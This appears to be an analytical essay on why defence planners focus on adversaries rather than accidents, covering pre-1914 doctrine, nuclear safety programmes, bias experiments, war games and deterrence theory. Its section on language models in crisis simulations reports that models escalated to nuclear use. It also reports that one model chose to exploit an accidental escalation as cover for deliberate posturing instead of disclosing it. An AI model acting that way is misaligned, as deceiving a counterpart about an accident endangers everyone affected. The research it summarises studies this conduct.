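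Europe's armies carried this preference to an extreme before the First World War. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, yet every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913, according to *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984). The French officer Ferdinand Foch tried to prove that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, he reasoned, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. His calculation did not account for the defenders being in trenches while the attackers ran across open ground.

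Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, traces these doctrines to quarrels between armies and civilians. In France, republican politicians wanted shorter military service, and the army feared losing its professional character. Both sides believed that reservists and short-service conscripts could defend the country but that only a professional army could attack. An offensive doctrine therefore helped the army argue for longer service. In 1911 the commander-in-chief, General Michel, proposed a defensive line along the Belgian border that relied on reservists. General Joffre used the offensive doctrine to discredit the plan, got Michel dismissed and took his job. Two years later Joffre won the return of three-year service.

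Russia's generals disagreed about whether to attack Germany or Austria-Hungary. No civilian had the power to choose, so Russia planned both attacks without enough troops for either. In Germany, according to Snyder, the general staff rigged a war game in 1912 to discredit the idea of defending against France while attacking Russia. It added Belgian and Dutch troops to the attacking side and gave the German defenders unrealistically few men. Earlier games had shown that a small German force could hold off the French.

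Van Evera argues that such plans made war more likely because they made it seem urgent to move first. A state gains from moving first only if it can prepare in secret, its head start changes the balance of forces, and that change lets it take or hold more territory. Leaders who believe conquest is easy expect to gain more territory by moving first, and they have a reason to hide their plans and grievances from a rival who might strike first. This secrecy makes a government that has misread its neighbour less likely to find out in time. Snyder is more sceptical about this part of the argument. He finds that no army thought a lead of a day or two would win the war, although fear of a German surprise attack on France did influence Russia's decision to mobilise.

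Lieber (2007) goes further and rejects the idea that a "cult of the offensive" caused the First World War. He argues that newly available documents show German leaders knew what they were doing and provoked the war to dominate Europe. If he is right, the war was largely a deliberate attack, and organisational interests better explain how the armies planned to fight than why Germany chose war.

Van Evera also limits his own theory, counting only imperial Germany and imperial Japan as full-blown cases of militarism and finding American officers no more hawkish than American civilians since 1945. France built the defensive Maginot Line between the world wars, so armies do not always prefer to attack. The French case before the First World War is still good evidence that an army can choose a war plan partly to win an argument at home.

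### Failures that planners never hear about

Planners can prepare only for accidents they know about. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal" in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresees. Other researchers replied that certain organisations, such as air traffic control, stay safe for long periods. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what such organisations need, including leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training and learning from near misses.

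Sagan's *Limits of Safety* (1993), based on American security archives, tested the two theories on US nuclear forces. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because few organisations have tighter discipline or a stronger reason to avoid accidents. Sagan nevertheless found a long series of near-catastrophes. Lecture slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, list four reasons he ended up even more pessimistic than Perrow: the dark side of discipline, conflicts of interest, limits on learning, and the difficulty of measuring safety.

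The limits on learning matter most for planning. A technician who reports her own mistake may damage her career and her commander's. The commander therefore has a reason to call the event minor, or to describe it as proof that the safeguards worked. Headquarters files it as a success, so a planner who later searches the files finds few failures to plan for. Military discipline can make this worse if loyalty to the unit discourages people from talking to outsiders.

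Sometimes the favourable account is correct. If one lock fails and a second one holds, the system has worked as designed. But Sagan argues that in several cases luck or one person's common sense prevented disaster, and neither is certain to be there next time. Adding another safeguard doesn't always help, because it also makes the system more complicated.

The Soviet Union's handling of an anthrax leak is an extreme case of concealment. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992. A health planner who believed the official account would have improved meat inspection and ignored the laboratory's air filters. The government had an extra reason to hide the accident, however, because it had signed a treaty banning biological weapons.

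People report more problems when reporting carries less risk for them. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots on behalf of the aviation regulator, which generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. NASA doesn't employ or punish the pilots, so they have less to fear from reporting to it.

### Credit and blame

Officials who fail to foresee an attack can lose their jobs. Within two weeks of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States removed the admiral and the general in charge of defending Hawaii. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the largest reorganisation of American intelligence in decades. The new office at the head of the intelligence agencies then wrote the country's first National Intelligence Strategy, partly to help prevent another such attack, according to *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence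 Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* (Bick and Potter, 2026).

Accidents also end careers. In 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, forced out the civilian and military heads of the US Air Force after serious mistakes in handling nuclear weapons. In one of them, a bomber crew had flown six missiles across the country without knowing they carried nuclear warheads. The navy dismissed the commander of its Seventh Fleet in 2017 after two collisions killed seventeen sailors.

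The bigger difference is in who gets credit when nothing happens. A general can claim that deterrence worked when a rival does not attack, and the claim may be true. People who prevent accidents get less credit, because hardly anyone asks why a pipe did not burst.

Short postings further weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that a base has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and an inspection programme would halve it. A commander who serves for two years has about a 4 per cent chance of an accident without the programme and a 2 per cent chance with it. Out of 100 commanders who skip the inspections, about 96 will leave with a clean record and more training days. Commanders face the same temptation with any danger that is unlikely to occur during their posting. An attack can be just as rare, but their superiors are likely to ask about the threat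 every week.

### Agencies built to watch foreign rivals

*Think Small* (Rovner, 2021) recounts that the US designed its intelligence agencies mainly to watch the Soviet Union, assess its forces and look for signs of attack. Relatively few people held the most useful information in the Cold War, such as war plans and missile designs, according to Defense One's *The US Intelligence Community Is Caught in a Collector's Trap* (2020). The agencies therefore invested in spies, message interception and satellites to obtain secrets. These methods work well for finding out what somebody is hiding, but they reveal little about a fault that nobody has noticed.

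Resource allocation keeps attention on rivals. The Cipher Brief's *Rethinking Concept of Global* explains that terrorism, weapons proliferation and countries such as China and Russia typically require a disproportionate share of investment, which leaves fewer spies and intercepts for everything else. The law also keeps the CIA focused abroad. The 1947 act that created the agency bars it from policing and internal security, so an accident at an American base, laboratory or company is mostly outside its responsibilities.

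### The argument after COVID-19

COVID-19 had no adversary behind it, yet by October 2020 it had killed more than 200,000 Americans. Cullen Hendrix and Morgan Bazilian argued that month in Just Security that a virus is not the kind of armed opponent that US security strategy was designed to identify, deter or coerce. They added that institutions respond badly to slow disasters and that agencies with relevant knowledge, such as those for the environment and agriculture, rarely join security discussions. They wanted the government to make pandemics and climate change clear priorities for the military and the intelligence agencies, and to change budgets, training and technology programmes to match.

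Defence institutions plan around adversaries partly because of how officials define security. Green (2020) suggests that most statesmen, past and present, would define a security threat as outside actors using or preparing large-scale violence. Patrick, in *COVID-19 and Climate Change Will Change the Definition of National Security*, blames a similar "violence paradigm" for the White House's 2018 decision to abolish the National Security Council's separate directorate for global health security and make the health department responsible for future pandemics. The department had little power to bring other agencies together. Tim Morrison, who ran the larger directorate that absorbed the global health staff, later denied that the change had weakened preparations.

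Rovner accepts that climate change and pandemics matter, but thinks the intelligence agencies should spend less effort on them. Scientists already publish most of what a government needs to know. When the CIA produced environmental studies in the 1990s, it duplicated the work of academics and the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency's advantage is in finding information that other governments hide, such as what President Xi privately thinks of American climate proposals and which of his advisers disagree. Rovner therefore proposes a "sensible division of labor", in which scientists study the general problem and spies look for the missing secrets.

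This is persuasive for climate science, but a division of labour works only if the other party can do its share. If Patrick is right about the health department, the government gave it a job without the authority to carry it out. Rovner's reasoning also gives the agencies a role in tracking some accidents. Independent scientists could not investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak on site until the 1990s, so secret collection could provide information they lacked. It can do the same for accidents inside a rival's missile force, which no university can study from published data.

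Some of Rovner's reasons concern the agencies' own standing. He worries that they will lose influence with policymakers and attract fewer recruits if their work looks like ordinary research. He may be right, and those losses may also make their advice worse, but critics have this kind of reason in mind when they accuse institutions of protecting themselves.

### The case for specialisation

A similar argument supports the armed forces' focus on adversaries. Enemies adapt, so defence planners can never finish their work, whereas an engineer who replaces a corroded valve has solved the problem for years. It can therefore be right to spend more on countering enemies than on preventing accidents, even if both would do the same harm.

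A sensible planner compares what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose attacks and accidents each cause expected losses of $100 million a year. Spending another $1 million on defence would reduce losses from attacks by $3 million, while spending it on inspections would reduce losses from accidents by only $2 million, because engineers have already fixed the easiest faults. The money should go to defence. But if nobody had yet looked for the easy faults and inspections would save $5 million, the money should go to inspections. Total spending on each danger doesn't show which of these situations a country is in.

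Defence institutions also have specialists who handle safety. Each of the main American services has its own safety centre, and weapons engineers work to written standards. If these people do their jobs well, strategists have little reason to discuss technical faults. Leaving accidents out of a strategy document doesn't show that an institution is unconcerned about them, just as leaving fire drills out of a sales plan doesn't show that a company is unconcerned about fire.

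The case for planning around adversaries has two weaknesses. First, accident risks change over time, because an organisation that has gone years without a disaster tends to relax its rules and run its equipment harder. Second, some dangers are no specialist's responsibility. A safety engineer works to prevent a patrol aircraft from crashing, and a war planner decides what to do if the rival shoots it down, but neither is responsible for making sure that the government can tell a crash from an attack within the first few hours.

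### How the US Navy made submarine accidents a priority

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress forty years later that *Thresher* had about 3,000 such joints. At its last refit, workers had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, but only where this would not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those were below standard, a rate that would mean more than 400 defective joints across the submarine.

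The navy set up the SUBSAFE programme the same year. It covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface in an emergency. Builders must document the materials and the work on each of these parts, auditors check the records, and a submarine needs a certificate to operate without restrictions. The navy had lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not fully certified. Better designs probably account for some of the improvement, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats.

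The navy's reactor programme controlled safety strictly from the start. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than three decades and personally interviewed the officers who applied to join. A presidential order of 1982 gave his successors eight-year terms and made them answerable to both the navy and the energy department. A director who stays for eight years is much more likely than a two-year commander to still be in charge when neglected maintenance causes trouble. The navy says it has never had a reactor accident.

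Several conditions helped these programmes. An accident would have damaged the navy's mission, since a sunk submarine cannot fight and a leaking reactor could lead ports to turn nuclear ships away. Safety officials had the power to hold up a vessel, which the people testing *Thresher*'s joints had lacked. They also had something definite to inspect. Reason (1997) warns that organisations often take safety seriously only briefly after a bad accident, and that a lasting safety culture comes from practical measures. Certificates and audits are such measures, and they continue after the people who remember the accident have retired.

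Doing the same for miscalculation would be harder. An inspector can test a pipe joint with ultrasound, but has no comparable way to test whether a rival will misread a patrol. The harm from such a mistake would also fall on everyone caught up in the war, not just the navy.

### Telling self-interest from a sensible division of labour

The Navy programmes are consistent with both explanations, because they are a good example of specialisation but also protected the navy's own ships and crews. A better test compares accidents that mainly hurt the institution with those that mainly hurt outsiders, such as foreign civilians or an ally drawn into war by a crisis. An institution that cared only about itself would work hard to prevent the first kind and neglect the second. If institutions divided labour sensibly, they would make sure somebody dealt with both kinds in proportion to the harm.

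Researchers can also look for cases where several organisations assess the same enemy from similar information. If the estimates differ according to who would gain from a larger budget, as they did over the missile gap, self-interest is a more likely cause than expertise, because differences in expertise should produce errors in both directions, including some that cost an organisation money.

The balance between responding to threats and protecting autonomy can shift within one organisation. Miller (2005), in *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, examined how the US Army changed its doctrine during the twentieth century. Outside threats explained much of the change, particularly in the first half of the Cold War, but the army's wish for autonomy showed more clearly towards the end. For accidents, near misses can help reveal a ministry's motive when they kill nobody but show a larger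 danger than planners had assumed. A ministry weighing costs and benefits would respond by moving money or staff, while a self-protective one would be more likely to wait for a public disaster.

The simplest way to check whether a defence ministry has given a danger to specialists or neglected it is to ask who is responsible for it and whether they can stop an operation. For a defective submarine hull, the US Navy can name the office responsible and show the hull's certificate. If a ministry cannot name anyone responsible for considering how a rival would interpret one of its accidents, it has neglected that danger.

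## Experiments on how people judge accidents and rivals

When a patrol aircraft disappears near a rival's coast, the government that sent it has to judge whether the loss was deliberate, often with little evidence. Psychologists and political scientists have studied such judgements using short written scenarios, simulated crises and war games, and some now have AI models play the national leaders. People tend to see ambiguous acts as intentional, especially when they are in a hurry. It is less clear that this tendency leads officials to choose force, and in some simulated crises they became more cautious.

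### Reading intention into ambiguous acts

The sentence "He set the house on fire" could describe an arsonist or a man who forgot a pan on the stove. In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) gave participants such sentences and asked whether each described something done on purpose or by accident. Half had to answer quickly, and this group chose "on purpose" significantly more often. Rosset concludes that people assume intention by default, which she calls the *intentionality bias*.

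In another of her experiments, one group judged whether the acts described in 12 sentences were intentional, and a control group judged whether they were pleasant. The first group remembered more of the unintentional acts than the control group did. They may have first assumed that these acts were intentional and then had to correct themselves, and the extra effort may have made the acts easier to remember. Alcohol seems to have a similar effect to haste. According to Shortcogs, a website about cognitive biases, people who have been drinking read too much intention into ambiguous acts.

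The effect of haste was statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but it could still be small. Rosset's participants also had nothing at stake and no rival to suspect. Grammar may explain part of the result, because a sentence that starts with "he" already presents somebody as doing something, whereas "The house caught fire" might suggest an accident.

Assuming intent is often reasonable, since people do most things on purpose, but the assumption does more harm when accidents are common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patrol aircraft disappear near hostile coasts, 90 because of accidents and 10 because of attacks. An analyst recognises every attack but mistakes 5 per cent of the accidents for attacks. On average she will make 14.5 accusations, and 4.5 of them (31 per cent) will be wrong. If haste raises her error rate to 20 per cent, she will make 28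 accusations, and 18 of them (64 per cent) will be wrong. But if 90 of the losses were attacks and only 10 were accidents, the same hasty analyst would be wrong in just 2 of 92 accusations. An institution that expects mostly attacks will therefore see little reason to slow her down.

Commanders may have less time for such judgements in future. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that in the war against Iran, US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, an AI tool for finding targets, to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Minutes are still far longer than a snap judgement about a sentence takes, and commanders could use the time they save to check the information. Whether they do probably depends on how soon they expect the enemy to act.

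### Whether known biases favour hawks

In the late 2000s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that most of the biases psychologists had documented make hawkish advice more persuasive than it should be. People overrate their chances of winning, and they attribute a rival's hostile acts to its character even when its circumstances would explain them equally well. They also dismiss an offer because the rival made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation.

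Another bias on the list is a willingness to gamble to avoid a certain loss. Suppose someone must either lose $890 for sure or take a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people prefer the gamble, even though it loses slightly more on average ($900). A leader losing a war faces a similar choice if he can either accept defeat or fight on with a small chance of avoiding it. Kahneman and Renshon did not claim that hawks are always wrong, since some rivals really are hostile.

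Their argument is about the balance of biases, so it depends on which ones they count. Kahn and colleagues cite contrary evidence that people consistently blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, even when the outcome is the same. A leader who expects the public to judge this way has a reason not to fire at an unidentified aircraft. Security officials may face the opposite pressure, because governments have dismissed commanders for failing to anticipate an attack.

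Governments usually make these decisions in groups, but in experiments groups were just as susceptible as individuals to the biases that researchers associate with hawkishness. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups of equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. A cabinet therefore can't be relied on to correct a minister's assumption that a rival acted on purpose, unless someone brings new evidence.

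### Officials in simulated crises

In a survey experiment, researchers describe the same crisis to everyone but randomly vary one detail, so any difference in the answers must come from that detail or from chance. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) examined whether AI affects military decisions, a question they thought researchers had neglected. Officials might respond differently to a missile fired by an AI-enabled system than to one fired by a crew, or trust a warning more or less if it came from a machine. A Cato Institute summary of a talk by Lin-Greenberg describes survey experiments in which AI use by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected US national security practitioners' decisions in a crisis.

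This makes it unlikely that officials look only at the damage when they decide how to respond. It does not establish that AI makes retaliation more likely. An official could excuse the rival because a machine made the mistake, or blame its leaders for deploying a machine they did not control.

To test directly whether officials forgive accidents, researchers could describe the same strike and death toll to all participants and vary only the rival's explanation. Some would read that the rival had apologised for a malfunction, some that it had defended the strike, and others would get no explanation. Researchers could also give some participants independent evidence that the malfunction was real. This would show whether an apology works by itself or only when the victim can check the explanation, which matters for any agreement between rivals to warn each other about AI failures.

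Professionals are not always eager to escalate in crisis experiments. Christopher Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, according to the VCU Wilder School, a public policy school in Virginia. He compared crises without AI, crises in which AI supported decisions, and crises in which AI had the authority to make them. Participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in traditional crises.

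Both governments should have asked for more intelligence in the imaginary crisis over the missing aircraft. If the strangeness of a real AI incident leads officials to ask for more intelligence too, there could be more time for an investigation. That caution may fade as AI becomes familiar. Waiting is also useful only if the rival waits too, and a government that expects an attack within hours may not think it has time to look for more evidence.

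### How designers put accidents into war games

A war game lets people try out decisions over several rounds. The designer divides the players into sides, tells each side its goals and forces, and writes the opening event. The players then choose their moves. An umpire, who may use dice, tables of results or personal judgement, decides what happens and tells each side only what it could realistically know. In a game about the missing aircraft, the umpire might tell the patrolling side that its aircraft has vanished from radar and the coastal side that foreign warships are approaching.

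Players in such a game can miscalculate without the designer planning it, because the coastal side doesn't know why the warships are coming and may guess wrong. But the designer has to add accidents, since a missile crew in a game fires only when a player orders it to, and its equipment works unless the rules allow it to fail. If she wants a crew to launch a live missile during a drill, she has to write this into the opening, have the umpire announce it, or set a probability and roll a die.

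Someone designing an exercise may have good reasons to leave accidents out. Senior officers can spare only a day or two, and a ministry that wants to know whether its forces could break a blockade needs a scenario that includes one. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) exercise on how AI advice might affect top-level decisions started with China imposing a blockade on Taiwan. This is a sensible way to put players under pressure, but it also means the scenario assumes from the start that a government caused the crisis on purpose.

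A scenario can remove doubt about intentions in other ways. In a survey described in the forum post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, about half the participants first imagined themselves as the US president during an AI crisis. They read that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly and that China would soon give it control of the military. Intelligence strongly indicated that China was deliberately hiding its actions, and the president could expect no further reliable information. Participants therefore could not discover that the secrecy came from confusion or embarrassment. The post's title suggests that reading about the crisis may have made people think cooperation more likely. That would be encouraging, but a survey estimate is weak evidence about what a frightened government would do.

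Planners who play only war games that begin with an attack learn little about how to tell whether an attack has happened. Their experience of fighting deliberate wars in these games can also make such wars seem more typical than they are. An accident would be easy to add. An umpire could tell half the teams that a missile launch was a malfunction, tell the other half only that a missile had hit a ship, and compare what they do.

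### Language models as players

Researchers have also given crisis decisions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues published a comparison between language models and 214 national security experts who had played a game about a US-China crisis, with no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, more cautiously write that the models' responses can be more aggressive and that they shifted when the scenario changed.

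Rivera and colleagues, also in 2024, had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and some began arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Both are early results from models that developers have long since replaced.

Payne's more recent study includes accidents. He ran 21 games between two invented nuclear powers, each led by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital. Payne gave each action a score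 between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the game could simulate an accident by replacing that action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The probability was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. It could say so in a public statement or let its rival believe the escalation was deliberate.

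Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. That figure mostly reflects the probabilities that Payne chose, so it is not evidence about how often real forces have accidents. If each side took ten nuclear-level actions, each with a 10 per cent risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent.

What the accidents led to is more interesting. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times, and only Gemini's was deliberate. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on the rival's capital and population centres. GPT-5.2 had described the tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but Gemini could see only the attack that followed. A historian who had just the list of actions would count all three as attacks. (A few of Payne's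 own footnotes do describe GPT-5.2's two attacks as choices, although his main text makes clear that they were accidents.)

Models sometimes tried to benefit from an accident instead of explaining it. In one game, Claude reasoned that its rival did not know an earlier escalation was accidental and might see it as part of a plan, which would provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. A real government could be tempted to do the same if looking reckless seemed more useful than looking incompetent. Rivals who set up a channel for reporting accidents would have to make honest reporting more beneficial than exploiting an accident.

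The models' mistakes about each other went in both directions. Gemini's predictions were on average 55 points more aggressive than what its opponents did, GPT-5.2's were 43 points too mild, and Claude's were close to accurate. GPT-5.2 also made the opposite error to the one Rosset studied, mistaking a deliberate act for something like an accident. When Claude deliberately went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and suggested that Claude might be unable to control its own escalation. A state that always accepts a rival's claim of malfunction could make the same mistake.

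At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight actions that made a concession. Payne finds the missing concessions "somewhat alarming". But his rules gave territory to whichever side took the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, so a concession normally lost territory. The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and in another that they would lose allies if they backed down. The games are therefore better evidence of how models play when escalation is rewarded than of how they would advise a government that could gain from a compromise.

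GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time pressure. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a test of alliance leadership, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in the full 40 turns.

### How much depends on the wording

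Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI tested the same kind of behaviour with single questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some scenarios. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the answer options, and collected about 380,000 responses.

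In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses involving the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these responses were threats. Gemini had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation, which it did in 58 per cent of responses.

These figures look much less alarming than Payne's, partly because each response is a single decision, whereas small risks add up over a long game. The rewards for escalation in Payne's game probably explain some of the large gap that remains.

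The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt also said that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike. Some of these differences could be strategically sensible, since a weak state may have fewer alternatives. But a single run with one wording can't establish that a model is hawkish or peaceful.

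People's answers also depend on wording, which is why survey experiments work. A government that wants to know how its officials would treat a rival's accident should therefore show them several descriptions of the accident, including some in which the evidence is ambiguous and the rival responds slowly.

### From volunteers to governments

Studies of students or the general public may exaggerate the errors trained officers would make. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target, then gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The experiment measured automation bias (relying on a machine too much) and algorithm aversion (distrusting it too readily). Either can be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues note that before the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's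 computer had identified it correctly and the crew rejected the result.

The cadets were less prone to these errors than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, and they adjusted their trust better. The comparison is limited because only 45 per cent of invited cadets completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, and all of them attended one American academy. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped, but they say they cannot prove it. The task also measured trust in advice about a target, not how cadets interpret a rival's intentions.

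Nobody in these experiments risks starting a war or losing a career or family. Fear might make real leaders more careful, and Payne believes it influenced how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis. Fear might also make leaders rush, and Rosset's participants saw the most intent when they were rushed.

Most experiments also leave out the institutions that would help a leader find out what happened. A survey respondent who reads that a missile has hit a ship cannot ask the navy for its radar records, talk to an ally or call the rival government. Assuming the worst may be reasonable for someone with no way to check. A real government can investigate, but its agencies may have been watching the rival for years, and will probably find evidence of hostility easier to supply than evidence of a malfunction.

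The choice of advisers matters too. The Center for Political Studies (2022) describes how the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and his co-authors estimated how hawkish 1,073 American decision-makers were, and examined 2,881 foreign policy discussions between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They argue that advisers' attitudes towards force shaped what the country did, even though the president had the final say. If so, two governments equally prone to suspect an attack could still respond differently to the same accident because one has more hawkish advisers.

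## What strategic theory says about preparing for attack and causing accidents

Hawkish and dovish advisers can agree about everything a rival has done and still disagree about why. Strategic theorists have tried to work out when each is right. Broadly, preparing for conflict makes a country safer if the rival would attack a weaker opponent, the preparations don't frighten the rival into striking first, and they don't cause more harm through accidents than they prevent through deterrence.

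### When firmness deters and when it frightens

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the disagreement in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In what he called the deterrence model, an aggressive state looks for weakness and treats each concession as a sign that it can get more. War starts because the defender looks unable or unwilling to fight. The usual example is Britain and France letting Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938.

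In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each arms out of fear and assumes the other knows its intentions are peaceful, so when the other arms in response, it sees this as proof of hostility. The usual example is Europe before 1914, although it is a poor one if Lieber is right that German leaders wanted the war.

The two models lead to opposite advice. Suppose the coastal state in the missing aircraft crisis moves its missiles out of their bases. An adviser who believes in the deterrence model would send more warships, while one who believes in the spiral model would pull the ships back and explain why they were there. The missile movement doesn't show which adviser is right, because frightened states and aggressive states both move missiles.

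A government that can't tell whether its rival is aggressive or frightened can still compare the risks of firmness and conciliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firmness leads to war 5 per cent of the time against an aggressive rival and 10 per cent of the time against a frightened one. Conciliation leads to war 20 per cent of the time against an aggressive rival and 2 per cent against a frightened one. If the government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is aggressive, the risk of war is 8 per cent with firmness and 9.2 per cent with conciliation. Firmness is safer in this case, even though the rival is probably just afraid. Conciliation becomes safer only if the chance that the rival is aggressive falls below about 35 per cent.

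Planners can therefore reasonably emphasise conflict without believing that most rivals are aggressive, but only if they have considered how much a threat damages relations with a frightened rival. An institution that relies only on the deterrence model will overlook that damage.

Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state can mine its own harbour or build shelters for its aircraft without knowing what its rival wants, because these measures hinder an aggressor and hardly alarm anyone else. The distinction is often hard to draw for AI, because a model that finds software flaws can help a government repair its own computers or break into its rival's.

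### The fear of being struck first

Two sides that both want peace can still end up fighting, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may fear that the householder is about to shoot, and the householder knows this, so each has a reason to fire first in self-defence.

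The invented scores below apply this idea to two nuclear-armed governments in the same position. Each score measures how good an outcome is for one government, with peace set at 100.

| Outcome | Score if nuclear forces are easy to destroy | Score if nuclear forces are hard to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side strikes | 100 | 100 |
| Only this side strikes | 90 | 50 |
| Both strike at once | 45 | 45 |
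| Only the rival strikes | 0 | 40 |

Peace is the best outcome in both columns. When forces are easy to destroy, a government that strikes a rival who would have held back loses 10 points compared with waiting. A government that waits while its rival strikes loses 45 points compared with striking at the same time. If *q* is the chance that the rival strikes, striking is better when 45*q* is greater than 10(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 18 per cent. When forces are hard to destroy, the first mistake loses 50 points and the second loses 5, so striking is better only when *q* is above 91 per cent.

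Now suppose forces are easy to destroy, and each government puts the chance of a strike at 10 per cent, so both wait. A radar fault then leads one of them to raise its estimate to 20 per cent, which makes striking look better than waiting. The other government learns about the false alarm. It knows that its rival isn't hostile but may now strike out of fear, so it has a reason to strike first. If their forces had been hard to destroy, both governments could have ignored the fault.

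Schelling concluded that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before they protect people. Some military spending therefore reduces the danger from accidents and miscalculation as well as from attack. For example, submarines that a rival can't find give both governments time to check a warning.

Conventional war can take away the time leaders have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Barry Posen described how this might happen in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). In a European war, NATO aircraft would have bombed Soviet radars to protect themselves, but the Soviet Union also needed radars to warn it of a nuclear attack. NATO navies hunting submarines in northern waters might have sunk some that carried nuclear missiles. NATO commanders would have seen these as ordinary operations, but Soviet leaders, losing both nuclear forces and warning systems, could have concluded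 that they had to use their remaining nuclear weapons or lose them.

Posen's mechanism moves a government from the right-hand column of the table to the left-hand one during the fighting, and it requires neither an accident nor a wish for nuclear war. Planners can reduce the risk by choosing different targets, but only if someone checks how the war plan would look to the rival.

### Why superiority can increase accidents

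In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, former navy secretary Richard Danzig makes a different objection to the pursuit of military strength. He argues that deterrence does not prevent accidents, though he accepts that the United States has good reasons to want better technology than its opponents and that superiority helps to deter them.

Danzig also argues that new military technology almost always spreads soon after somebody develops it. An American advance therefore gives more countries powerful and poorly understood systems, and those systems affect one another in more ways. Many of these countries will have lower safety standards than the United States and less money to spend on safety. A virus or computer program that escapes from one of them could do as much harm in America as in the country it came from. He concludes that progress towards superiority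 should be expected to increase the risk of losing control.

He also thinks that nobody can estimate this risk reliably, and that keeping a human in charge of each system gives little protection, and less over time. The figures here are therefore only illustrative. Suppose superiority cuts the annual risk of a serious attack from 2 to 1 per cent but raises the annual risk of an equally serious accident from 1 to 2.5 per cent. The total rises from 3 to 3.5 per cent, so the country is less safe even though deterrence has worked as intended.

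Changing the numbers can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Attack risk | Accident risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2% falls to 1% | 1% rises to 2.5% | 3% rises to 3.5% |
| More dangerous rival | 4% falls to 2% | 1% rises to 2.5% | 5% falls to 4.5% |
| Better safety engineering | 2% falls to 1% | 1% rises to 1.75% | 3% falls to 2.75% |
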